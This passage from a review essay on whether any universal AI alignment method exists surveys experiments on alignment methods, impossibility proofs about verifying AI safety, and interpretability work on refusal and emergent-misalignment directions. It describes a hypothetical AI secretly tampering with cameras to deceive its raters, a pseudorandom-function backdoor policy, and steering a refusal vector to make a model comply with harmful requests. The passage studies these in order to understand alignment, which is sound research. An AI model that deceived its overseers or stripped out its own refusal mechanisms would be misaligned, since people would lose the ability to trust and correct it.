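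The differences were larger when one model guided another. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) studied NUDGING, a method in which a small aligned model chooses the next token whenever a larger pretrained model gives no token a probability of at least 0.4. They tested combinations of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks.

On a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% alone, 59% with a small Gemma model as its guide and 27% with a small Qwen model. The choice of guide also mattered on the full test, where Gemma-2-9B solved 59% of the problems with a Llama guide and 50% with a Qwen guide, each with a margin of error under three points. In other combinations, the larger model did worse with guidance than alone. Guidance can fail even between models from the same family, as Qwen models guiding other Qwen models failed on all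 six benchmarks.

Gan and colleagues first suspected that the models' preferred tokens did not match. They found no significant correlation between this overlap and performance, but with only nine pairs of models, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Pairs tended to do worse when the guide intervened often. They think this is because the guide struggles at the same difficult points as the model it is helping, and its bad suggestions lead to further uncertainty and more interventions. Limiting the number of interventions made results worse because it removed good suggestions along with bad ones. Blending the two models' probabilities according to their confidence did not lower scores on the full tests, but it raised them by two points at most.

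The results on safety are less reliable than those on mathematics. On XSTest, which checks how models handle safe and unsafe requests, Gemma with a Llama guide scored 0.10 on a sample of 100 items and 0.90 on the full test. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large, so the two evaluations probably scored the answers differently.

### Different training on the same model

According to the argument's first premise, alignment properties also vary with the training regime. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied DPO and three other methods to the same fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard learning algorithm for RLHF. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer instead of comparisons between answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds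 a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The table shows how often each version accepted harmful requests. The first column uses prompts from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two use prompts from different sources.

| Training | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
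| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The four methods score within seven percentage points of one another on familiar prompts but range from 2.0% to 45.8% on DataAdvisor, so testing only familiar prompts would have missed most of the difference. A much larger Llama model assigned the scores, and it agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements in a validation sample.

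All four methods still reduced harmful answers on all three sets of prompts. Some of this improvement probably comes from the data, because the starting model had received no safety examples and the later training included them. The ranking of the methods depended on the aim. DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers to unfamiliar prompts, but their answers were often long-winded. PPO best balanced conciseness with offering constructive alternatives when refusing a request. Janiak and colleagues conclude that no single technique is best at everything, but this finding concerns trade-offs within one model and doesn't establish whether the ranking would change on another.

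Alignment training can also have side effects that differ between models. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) studies one such effect, the loss of variety in models' answers. Variety helps with monitoring because one way to detect a guess is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. This check fails if training makes the model repeat one answer whether or not it is right.

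Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The rate for the pretrained version of Qwen was also 1.0%, which suggests that Qwen's later training caused the increase. A monitor that relies on disagreement between answers would therefore be useless on more than a quarter of the questions with Qwen, but on only 1% with Mistral.

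The training recipe seems to matter too. Liu measured the single-group rate in two open models after successive stages of training. In Zephyr, which is built on Mistral, the rate was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, it was still 0% after SFT and only 0.5% after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Both developers used DPO, but on different models and with different preference data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

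The comparison across families has other weaknesses. The three models differ in size, and the measure is sensitive to answer length. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen's answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. The reported numbers also do not fit the stated definition. Two answers join a group if their similarity reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold should produce fewer questions with a single group. Liu reports the opposite, with rates of 28%, 40% and 55% at thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between the two versions of Qwen is large enough to hold despite considerable measurement error, but the ranking of the three families may not hold.

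### The same instruction in different languages

An alignment method can also give different results when the same model works in another language. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four studies totalling 1,584 simulated conversations. In each conversation, ten AI agents played people living in a closed facility under an authority figure, while sexual pressure, coercion and exclusion increased over 15 turns. Some or all of the agents received an extra instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive acts and to protect vulnerable people.

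Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and the sole author, devised an index of "collective pathology" to score the conversations:

index = z(private thought) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is the proportion of utterances with the feature, and z expresses that proportion in standard deviations from an average. Keyword lists identified sexual and protective content. Text in brackets or asterisks was counted as private thought, which Fukui treats as withdrawal from the group.

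The first study had 150 runs, 15 in each condition. In English, the index was much lower when all ten agents had the instruction than when none did (Hedges' g = −1.844, a difference of nearly two standard deviations). In Japanese, it was higher (g = +0.771, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92). The second study used 1,174 runs of Llama 3.3 70B in 16 languages. The instruction lowered the index in eight languages and raised it in the other eight, though the average increase in those eight was not statistically significant. In the third study, which had 180 runs, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling agents to address individuals by name. The agents used more names, but the index did not fall.

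Only the fourth study compared models, with 80 runs across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The instruction reduced the index in English in all three model families, but the reversal in Japanese occurred in only one model. If this is right, a fixed prompt can have a general effect in one language and a model-specific effect in another, and tests in English alone would miss the difference between models.

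The Japanese reversal is weak evidence of harm, however. In the 16-language study, private thought accounted for the whole split between the two groups of languages, with no significant difference in sexual content or protective speech. An agent that puts more of its text in brackets raises the index even if it treats the other agents no worse. A more direct measure from the first study suggests the opposite of harm. When all agents had the instruction, they refused forced intimacy 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were mostly appeals to group harmony that did not confront anyone. That may be true, but the index does not measure it.

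The design raises further doubts. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, so the reversal might come from mixing languages. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but describes the first as exploratory in the account of the methods. Fukui also reports standardising the first study's scores within each condition, which would have made every condition's average zero and left nothing to compare. Eighty runs are also few for three models and two languages. The English effect in the first study is large, but the confidence interval for the Japanese effect almost reaches zero.

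### From these methods to all methods

Someone who believes in a universal method can accept the sound results among these and still reject the conclusion, because the results are only inductive evidence about untried methods. How far that evidence extends depends on why the tried methods failed.

If DoLa fails because knowledge does not build up gradually in most models, then other methods that rely on gradual build-up should fail too. That would not count against DPO, which makes no such assumption. The implications of DPO's uneven results on code are less clear, because nobody knows why Llama improved and DeepSeek did not. The cause could be something that would make many kinds of fine-tuning fail, or it could be the data that each model generated for itself.

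The methods with uneven results work in different ways, which strengthens the induction. DoLa and guidance change the choice of tokens, function vectors change activations, and DPO changes parameters. But fewer of these results are failures than the second premise implies. DoLa on Qwen 2 72B and some of the guided pairs did worse than the untreated model. However, every method that Janiak and colleagues tested reduced harmful answers, and Fukui's instruction lowered the index in English in all three families, so a method can help some models more than others and still help them all.

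Choosing among the existing methods would avoid some of the failures but not all. For the fine-tuned code models, a developer could try SFT, DPO and BoNBoN and keep the original model if none of them helped. This would preserve Llama's gain and prevent CodeLlama's loss, but it would leave both DeepSeek models almost unchanged. Improving those models would require a method the researchers did not try, and only a different kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof, could show that no such method exists.

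## The case from theory: proofs that no universal method exists

Several papers offer mathematical proofs that would rule out untried methods as well as tried ones. Most concern a guarantee that a method works for every possible system, which is the strongest of the four senses of "universal". An important difference between the proofs is that some are about methods that change a system and others are about methods that only check one.

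### A policy that no technique can align

Yao's theorem "No Universal Alignment Technique" comes closest to the conclusion of the argument from variation. According to Yao, for any countable set of alignment techniques there is a policy that none of them aligns. A policy is a function from a system's inputs to its outputs, and a technique is an algorithm that takes a policy and returns a modified one. A set is countable if its members can be numbered A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which is true of algorithms because each is a finite piece of text. A policy's alignment error ε measures how many inputs lead it to a harmful output, so perfect alignment means ε = 0. The theorem claims that some policy π* satisfies

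ε(A_i(π*)) > 0 for every i

The proof is a diagonal argument, the kind that Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers. Cantor constructed a number that differs from each number on the list in at least one digit. Yao's version can be put in terms of two outputs, 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and inputs of the form (i, y), where i is the number of a technique and y is any other data. The policy π* works as follows:

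1. On input (i, y), it applies technique A_i to π_safe, a simple policy that always gives the safe output.
2. It runs the resulting policy on y and records the output o.
3. It outputs the opposite, 1 − o.

Yao concludes that every technique A_k leaves π* unsafe on inputs that begin with k, because on those inputs π* does the opposite of what A_k counts as safe.

This conclusion is false, and the always-safe policy in the proof provides a counterexample. Suppose technique C, number 7 on the list, ignores the policy it receives and returns π_safe. On input (7, y), π* applies C to π_safe, gets π_safe back, records its output of 0, and outputs 1, which is harmful. But applying C to π* returns π_safe, which outputs 0 on every input, including (7, y). C therefore aligns π*, and it would align any other policy too.

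The proof fails because it only specifies what π* does before a technique modifies π*, while the theorem is about what the modified policy does. Yao appeals to a "self-referential loop", but there is no loop because π* applies A_k to π_safe, not to itself. Self-reference would not fix the proof either. Programs can obtain their own code, so π* could apply A_k to itself and do the opposite of what the resulting policy does, but C would still replace π* with π_safe.

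### What a repaired theorem would need

C is useless in practice, because a chatbot that gives the same safe reply to everything helps nobody. A repaired theorem would have to exclude C by requiring techniques to preserve a policy's usefulness, for example by leaving every safe output unchanged and altering only the harmful ones.

Under Yao's definitions, even this requirement is too weak. Yao measures harm with a function H that depends only on the output, with H = 0 for safe outputs. A technique F can therefore filter the outputs of any policy:

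F(π)(x) = π(x) if H(π(x)) = 0, and a safe default otherwise

F keeps every safe output and removes every harmful one, as long as the policy always produces an output and F can compute H. Yao would have difficulty rejecting the second condition, because another proof in the same paper relies on a quick check of whether a single output is unsafe.

To exclude F, a theorem would also need a kind of harm that techniques cannot feasibly detect. Yao's Theorem 5.5, "Trap Universality", appears to supply this with cryptography. It covers techniques that are "capability-preserving", and claims that for any such technique there is a policy with a hidden backdoor whose safety remains infeasible to verify after treatment. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom function (PRF), whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks its secret key k:

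π*(x) = catastrophic if the first bit of PRF_k(x) is 1, and safe otherwise

Yao argues that a technique without the key cannot remove the catastrophic outputs, and that a verifier would need a circuit that grows exponentially with input length.

However, the first bit is 1 for about half of all inputs. Someone who tried 20 random inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing no catastrophe, so this backdoor is very easy to find. A hidden backdoor would need a far rarer trigger. The theorem's notion of capability also has little to do with usefulness. It requires the treated policy to stay in the same complexity class and to have a circuit almost as large as the original's. A technique could meet this requirement by returning π_safe padded with idle circuitry. If size instead means the smallest circuit that computes the same function, the technique could return something complicated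 but harmless. F shows a further weakness in the argument, because it blocks the catastrophic outputs as they appear and never needs the key.

Großmann describes a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter on prompts can tell harmful requests from benign ones. They also identified settings in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. That would defeat F in those settings, although it doesn't show that the models developers train are like this.

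Realistic conditions on a technique can also lead to real limits. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies techniques that preserve a model's support, meaning the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has this property in its ideal form. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective is

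π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gives a harmful answer some probability and all rewards are finite, the trained model gives it some probability too. Suppose the harmful answer starts at 1%, its reward is 10 points below that of every other answer, and β = 1. Training would reduce its probability to about one in two million, but never to zero. This limit applies to any model trained to that optimum, and C does not escape it by being useless, because C does not preserve support. But the limit only rules out perfect safety. A larger gap in reward makes the harmful answer as rare as the developer likes.

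Another of Yao's theorems states that the parameter settings that make a network robustly safe have zero volume. If this were true, it would threaten every training method, because training would almost never find such a setting. The proof uses a safety margin M(w), which changes continuously with the parameters w, and counts a network as safe if M(w) ≥ ε, where ε is the required margin, not an error rate. But if a network's margin is strictly above ε, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes to its parameters keep it above ε, so the safe settings around it have positive volume. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with zero volume, because 0.372% of its 50,000 random linear policies had a probability of causing harm below the chosen threshold of 1%.

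### Rice's theorem and the limits of checking

Impossibility proofs about checking a system have a much firmer basis. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It concerns behaviour if it depends only on the function the program computes, not on its code. The theorem covers "never gives a harmful output" but not "has at most 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting.

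The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that someone had an algorithm for deciding property P. Choose a function q that has P, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. For any program M and input w, write a new program M′ that does the following with its own input y:

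1. Run M on w.
2. If that run ever stops, compute q(y) and output the result.

If M stops on w, M′ computes q and has property P. If M runs forever, M′ never outputs anything and lacks P. The supposed algorithm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining M′, but no algorithm can solve that problem. If P is a safety property that programs with no output satisfy, the same argument works with a harmful function in place of q.

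In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) applied this to AI. They assumed we already have a function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. Then they imagined a verifier that reads any model's code and reports whether all its outputs would satisfy J. An adversarial model could run the verifier on its own code, then produce unacceptable outputs if the verifier approves it and only acceptable ones if the verifier rejects it. Any such verifier is therefore wrong about at least one model.

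Melo and colleagues did not conclude that alignment is impossible. Their proof concerns arbitrary programs, and developers do not have to start with one. They can begin with components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them in ways that preserve this. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of the paper, also describes a filter like F, with J in place of H. If J rejects an output, the system gives a default output that J accepts. This works for any model that is certain to stop, including an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never stop, so Melo and colleagues would limit its number of steps.

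The filter shows why Rice's theorem does not rule out a universal alignment method: a method can make models aligned without determining which ones already were. Given J, the filter aligns every model that stops, including the adversarial one if it stops. It is much less impressive as a practical method because writing J is the hard part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that could recognise every dishonest or manipulative answer would already solve much of the alignment problem.

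A related argument concerns a single powerful system rather than all programs. The 2026 paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. The problem remains even for one fixed system if it can run any program a user gives it, because its behaviour then depends on arbitrary programs. Limiting its running time makes its behaviour checkable in principle, but also limits what it can do.

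### Three demands on a verifier

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines Rice's theorem with results about finite systems. It concludes that no algorithm for certifying a highly expressive AGI as safe can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

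The task is easy if the verifier doesn't have to be infallible, because it can approve everything, or if it doesn't have to be complete, because it can reject everything. But some incomplete verifiers are useful. In proof-carrying code, for example, a system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. The verifier only has to check the proof, which can be fast, but the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

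Tractability makes a difference in only one of the cases that the theorem covers.

| What the verifier must handle | Infallible and complete | Also tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Every program, with no limit on time or memory | Impossible (Rice) | Impossible |
| One property across all finite configurations | Impossible (Trakhtenbrot) | Impossible |
| One fixed, finite system | Possible by exhaustive search | Impossible in the worst case, on standard assumptions |

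The middle row relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every property whether it holds in all finite configurations. Each configuration can be searched completely, but there are infinitely many of them.

For one finite system, the obstacle is the amount of searching. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Cleverer methods can often avoid checking every case, but Yao gives a simple construction that shows why they will not always work. Take a logical formula with m variables and build a policy that acts safely exactly when the variables' values make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Testing this is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems in general.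 The unverifiability paper argues that specifications for self-improving systems can be even harder to verify.

The paper also argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI to machines that stop only moves the difficulty from the individual system to the collection of all finite systems. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to certify every system by exhaustive search, but it does not affect the filter, whose design ensures that its outputs satisfy J on a machine of any size.

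A further theorem concerns systems that modify themselves. The paper represents modification as a rule Φ that turns a program into its successor, and applies Rice's theorem to the property that a program is safe if and only if its successor is safe. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property. The paper infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive a lasting certificate of safety. This goes too far, because a program that alternates forever between two harmless replies never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will remain safe. The paper acknowledges that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though this reduces the system's ability to improve.

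These are all worst-case results, so they have limited implications for any particular model. Großmann, who relies on them, concedes that they do not make every restricted system or alignment property hard to verify. The unverifiability paper similarly treats how a particular deployed system behaves as an empirical question that no universal theorem can settle.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) made a similar distinction in *Impossibility Results in AI*, after surveying dozens of such results. They sorted the results by what causes the impossibility: deduction (which includes Rice's theorem), indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs or intractability. They concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They also found that some theorems depend on assumptions that limit their use. For instance, one proof that humans cannot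 control advanced AI is about perfect control, and it applies equally to controlling other people and even oneself.

### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem, in the survey's induction category, seems closer to the experiments because it compares methods by their performance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for optimisation in 1997. If all possible problems are equally likely, every search method that never tries the same option twice performs equally well on average.

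For example, a developer might have three settings of an alignment method, A, B and C, and time to try two of them on a new model. Each setting either works (1) or fails (0), so there are eight possible patterns of results. One plan is to try A and then B if A fails. Another is to try A and then C.

| A | B | C | A, then B | A, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
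| 0 | 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both plans succeed on six of the eight patterns, and so does any other plan that tries two different settings. When all eight patterns are equally likely, learning that A has failed gives the developer no information about B or C.

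The usual reply is that real problems are not an even sample of all possible problems, and Micah Goldblum and colleagues have made it for machine learning. Brcic and Yampolskiy also note that "free lunches" return once the problems have more structure. Suppose that A and B are nearly identical learning rates, so that they always work or fail together. Only the patterns 000, 001, 110 and 111 remain. Trying A and then C now succeeds on three of the four, while trying A and then B succeeds on two, so when A fails, it is better to try something unlike A.

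Language models appear to have this kind of structure. For example, the susceptibility rankings that Domingues and colleagues found were similar across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.80. If every pattern of results had been equally likely, the average would have been close to zero. But structure only makes it possible for one method to do better than the rest. A developer still has to find a method that suits the structure, and if the true pattern for some model is 000, none of the available settings will work, whatever order they are tried in.

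### Why differences between models are not evidence for the theorems

The impossibility proofs would still hold if every AI company released an exact copy of the same model. Both premises of the argument from variation would then be false, because all models in use would have the same values and respond identically to every method. Rice's theorem would still be true, because its proof uses only programs that someone could write. The limits on verifiers would also remain, as would No Free Lunch, which averages over all possible problems, whether or not any real model presents them.

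The theorems hold whether or not models differ, so differences between models are not evidence for them. The theorems also don't explain those differences. Rice's proof, for example, gives no reason to expect the same fine-tuning to corrupt Ministral-3-14B and leave Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged.

The experiments and the proofs therefore do not form one cumulative case. Observations bear on the theory only by showing whether a theorem's assumptions fit the real world. The correlation of 0.80 counts against applying the No Free Lunch theorem to these models, because it suggests that the theorem's assumptions do not fit them.

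### Searching for a method that works in the worst case

Some researchers try to design alignment methods that would work even in the worst case. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this approach in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposed methods depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. Christiano is looking for one that would work whatever those facts turn out to be, which would make it universal in a very strong sense.

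Christiano alternates between proposing a training algorithm and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails. For example, an AI might predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan and choose plans whose predicted footage people rate highly. If it understands the world better than its raters do, it might find a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras to produce attractive but false footage. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but because the story is plausible, he rejects the algorithm and looks for another.

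The stories also have to be consistent. One had an AI simulate the world atom by atom, without forming the higher-level concepts people use. Christiano noticed that this was inconsistent, because the AI's own computer would have to be part of the simulation. A more complicated version, in which the AI reasons in concepts that are alien to people, avoided the inconsistency and still described a case where the algorithm fails.

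This standard differs from those in the impossibility theorems in two ways. First, a method must be competitive: developers who use it must not fall far behind those who don't, so replacing every model with an always-safe one would not count. Second, it has to work only on models that machine learning could plausibly produce. A program that runs the verifier on itself and then acts contrary to the result is a counterexample to a universal verifier, but it matters to Christiano only if training might produce something like it.

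Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and did not expect a literal proof of safety even then. "Plausible" has no exact definition, which Christiano accepts as a reason for scepticism. Researchers might also miss a failure story that is true. If every algorithm fails, Christiano would try to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment is impossible, and would count this as a second kind of success. Such an account would be more relevant to real AI development than Yao's theorem, because it would be about systems that training could plausibly produce.

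*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of ARC's researchers, describes the organisation's current plan to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The aim is to catch failures too rare to appear in any test. But most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's parameters could be scrambled like this, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore intends to watch training and record new structure as it forms, which gives the method information that a verifier of finished programs lacks. So far, the researchers have an estimator that beats random sampling on average for simple networks with random parameters, but they do not yet fully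 understand any non-trivial case of the structure that training adds.

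## The case for shared mechanisms inside models

The impossibility proofs don't show whether the models that developers actually train have enough in common for one method to work on all of them. Observing behaviour doesn't show this either, because models with the same internal mechanism can behave differently. Suppose two models both represent how harmful a request is on a scale from 0 to 1, but one refuses above 0.4 and the other above 0.7. Only the first will refuse requests that score between those thresholds, but a method that acts on the scale could work on both models. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, have looked for shared mechanisms, mostly those behind refusal and emergent misalignment.

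### One form of refusal in many models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, and found that the resulting direction largely governed whether the model refused. When they added this direction to Gemma 7B's activations, for example, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The result held for models whose developers had instilled safety by fine-tuning on examples (Qwen and Yi) and for those whose developers had used preference optimisation (Gemma and Llama).

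However, each vector works only in its own model unless someone finds a mapping between two models' activations. In all 13 models, refusal varies along a direction that the same method can find, but the direction itself differs from model to model.

Even the form of refusal is more complicated than a single direction. A model may decline a request because it is harmful, impossible for the model to fulfil, or too vague. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate vectors for eleven categories of refusal in three models. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Gemma 2 9B, typical similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The categories still have a lot in common,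 since two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always have a similarity close to 0.

Steering with any of the eleven vectors had much the same effect. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The vectors differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

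To explain this, the team used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each activation into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it from the text that activates it. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one or a few. This fits the idea of a shared mechanism with local variations, although differences between vectors are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. The vectors' contribution also varied across the three models. The vector for mistaken refusals of harmless requests accounted for 73.5% of Qwen's refusals of harmful requests, 32.9% of Llama's and only 4.0% of Gemma's.

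### Shared recognition, different responses

A comparison of four models shows that models with similar internal information can behave differently. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a companion study of how models respond in Chinese to politically sensitive questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time, and Phi-4-mini was evasive 59% of the time. Yet in all four models, including DeepSeek-R1, a simple classifier could identify sensitive questions from the activations, with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy on political topics left out of its training. Testing on held-out topics was an important control because, without it, classifiers trained on arbitrary labels could also score 100%.

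This is good evidence that the models recognise the same thing and differ in what they do next. It does not show that they represent sensitivity in the same way, and Frank does not claim that it does. Recognition is also fairly easy, since any model that predicts text well should be able to tell what a question is about. The result supports the idea of a universal recipe for detecting sensitive requests more than one for making models respond well to them.

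Frank then looked for the step between recognition and refusal. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in a middle layer responds to the sensitive content, and heads in later layers strengthen the signal towards refusal. Frank calls the first head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. They occur in the same order in all three models, but the gate is in layer 17 in Qwen and layer 13 in the other two. Five of the six later heads tested in Qwen depended partly on the gate, as did three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

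The gate is only a small part of the mechanism. By Frank's measure, it accounted for about 1% to 8% of the difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts, and Phi refused all 30 test prompts even without it. Frank also found candidate heads in nine more models but did not run the tests that would confirm their role.

### The refusal direction in different languages

A shared component is easier to test for within one model, because researchers can reuse a vector without mapping it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and extracted a refusal vector from each language. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the vectors for different languages were nearly parallel. A vector from English, German, Chinese or Thai controlled refusal in every other language in which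 the model normally refused harmful requests. Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B stopped the model from complying with harmful requests in most languages. This is a shared component in the strict sense, although only across languages within a model.

Sharing a direction did not make the model equally safe in every language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so a harmful prompt may not move the activations far enough along the direction to cause a refusal. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when the points in each group lie close together and far from the other group. Llama scored 0.50 in English, but it scored lower in German (0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32), where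 it complied far more often. Poor separation may well contribute to unsafe responses, but this score doesn't predict which languages are unsafe.

Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for training language models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) therefore repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English vector reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

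The Belarusian vector also transferred well to most of the other languages. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik vectors had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. This is probably because the model rarely refused in those languages, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts contained little information about refusal.

The conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Ivanova measures each effect as a share of the largest change possible, much as the EMERGE benchmark does. On this scale, the Tajik vector scored 0 on Tajik and 0.06 on Bashkir, but the reported compliance rates imply about 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian. The score on Tajik is also uncertain because the model initially refused only 8% of the Tajik prompts.

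Choosing the layer separately for each language might work better. Bashkir's refusal vector most resembled the English one in layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's in layers 20 to 25, but Ivanova took the English and Belarusian vectors from layer 30. If vectors from those other layers affect behaviour, the procedure for choosing a layer would be universal across these languages, even though no single layer works for all of them. The study used one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

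A vector for the assistant's general character shows a similar decline. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity with the English vector of 0.918 for high-resource languages, 0.860 for medium-resource ones and 0.713 for low-resource ones. The vector was also about half as long in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Similarity between languages seems to be a matter of degree, and it is weakest for languages with the least training data.

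### A convergent direction for misalignment

Emergent misalignment may have its own direction in a model's activations. Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed one in 2025, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises their method. They took a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned. Soligo's team also removed the direction from misaligned models by subtracting the part of each activation that lay along it. In one model, this reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

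The direction is called convergent because models fine-tuned on different datasets produced very similar vectors, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the vector found in one model also made others more aligned. If this held generally, a developer could find the direction once and use it against misalignment from any source, at least within one base model.

The evidence was narrower than the word "convergent" suggests. The datasets varied, but every model in the comparison was a low-rank fine-tune of one released model, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out. Soligo and colleagues themselves warned that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

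Similar directions also do not prove that the same parts of the network produce them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises this as an open question and adds that even if the same attention heads are involved in two models, they may function differently in each.

A result from Soligo and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. When they removed the direction from just the changes that the fine-tuned parameters made directly, misalignment only fell from 17% to 13%. Most of the effect therefore seems to arise later, as the original network processes those changes.

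### Misaligned personas

According to the persona account, the original network contributes the many kinds of character it learned to imitate during pretraining, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers. Because those characters also behave badly in other ways, the model becomes misaligned on unrelated questions.

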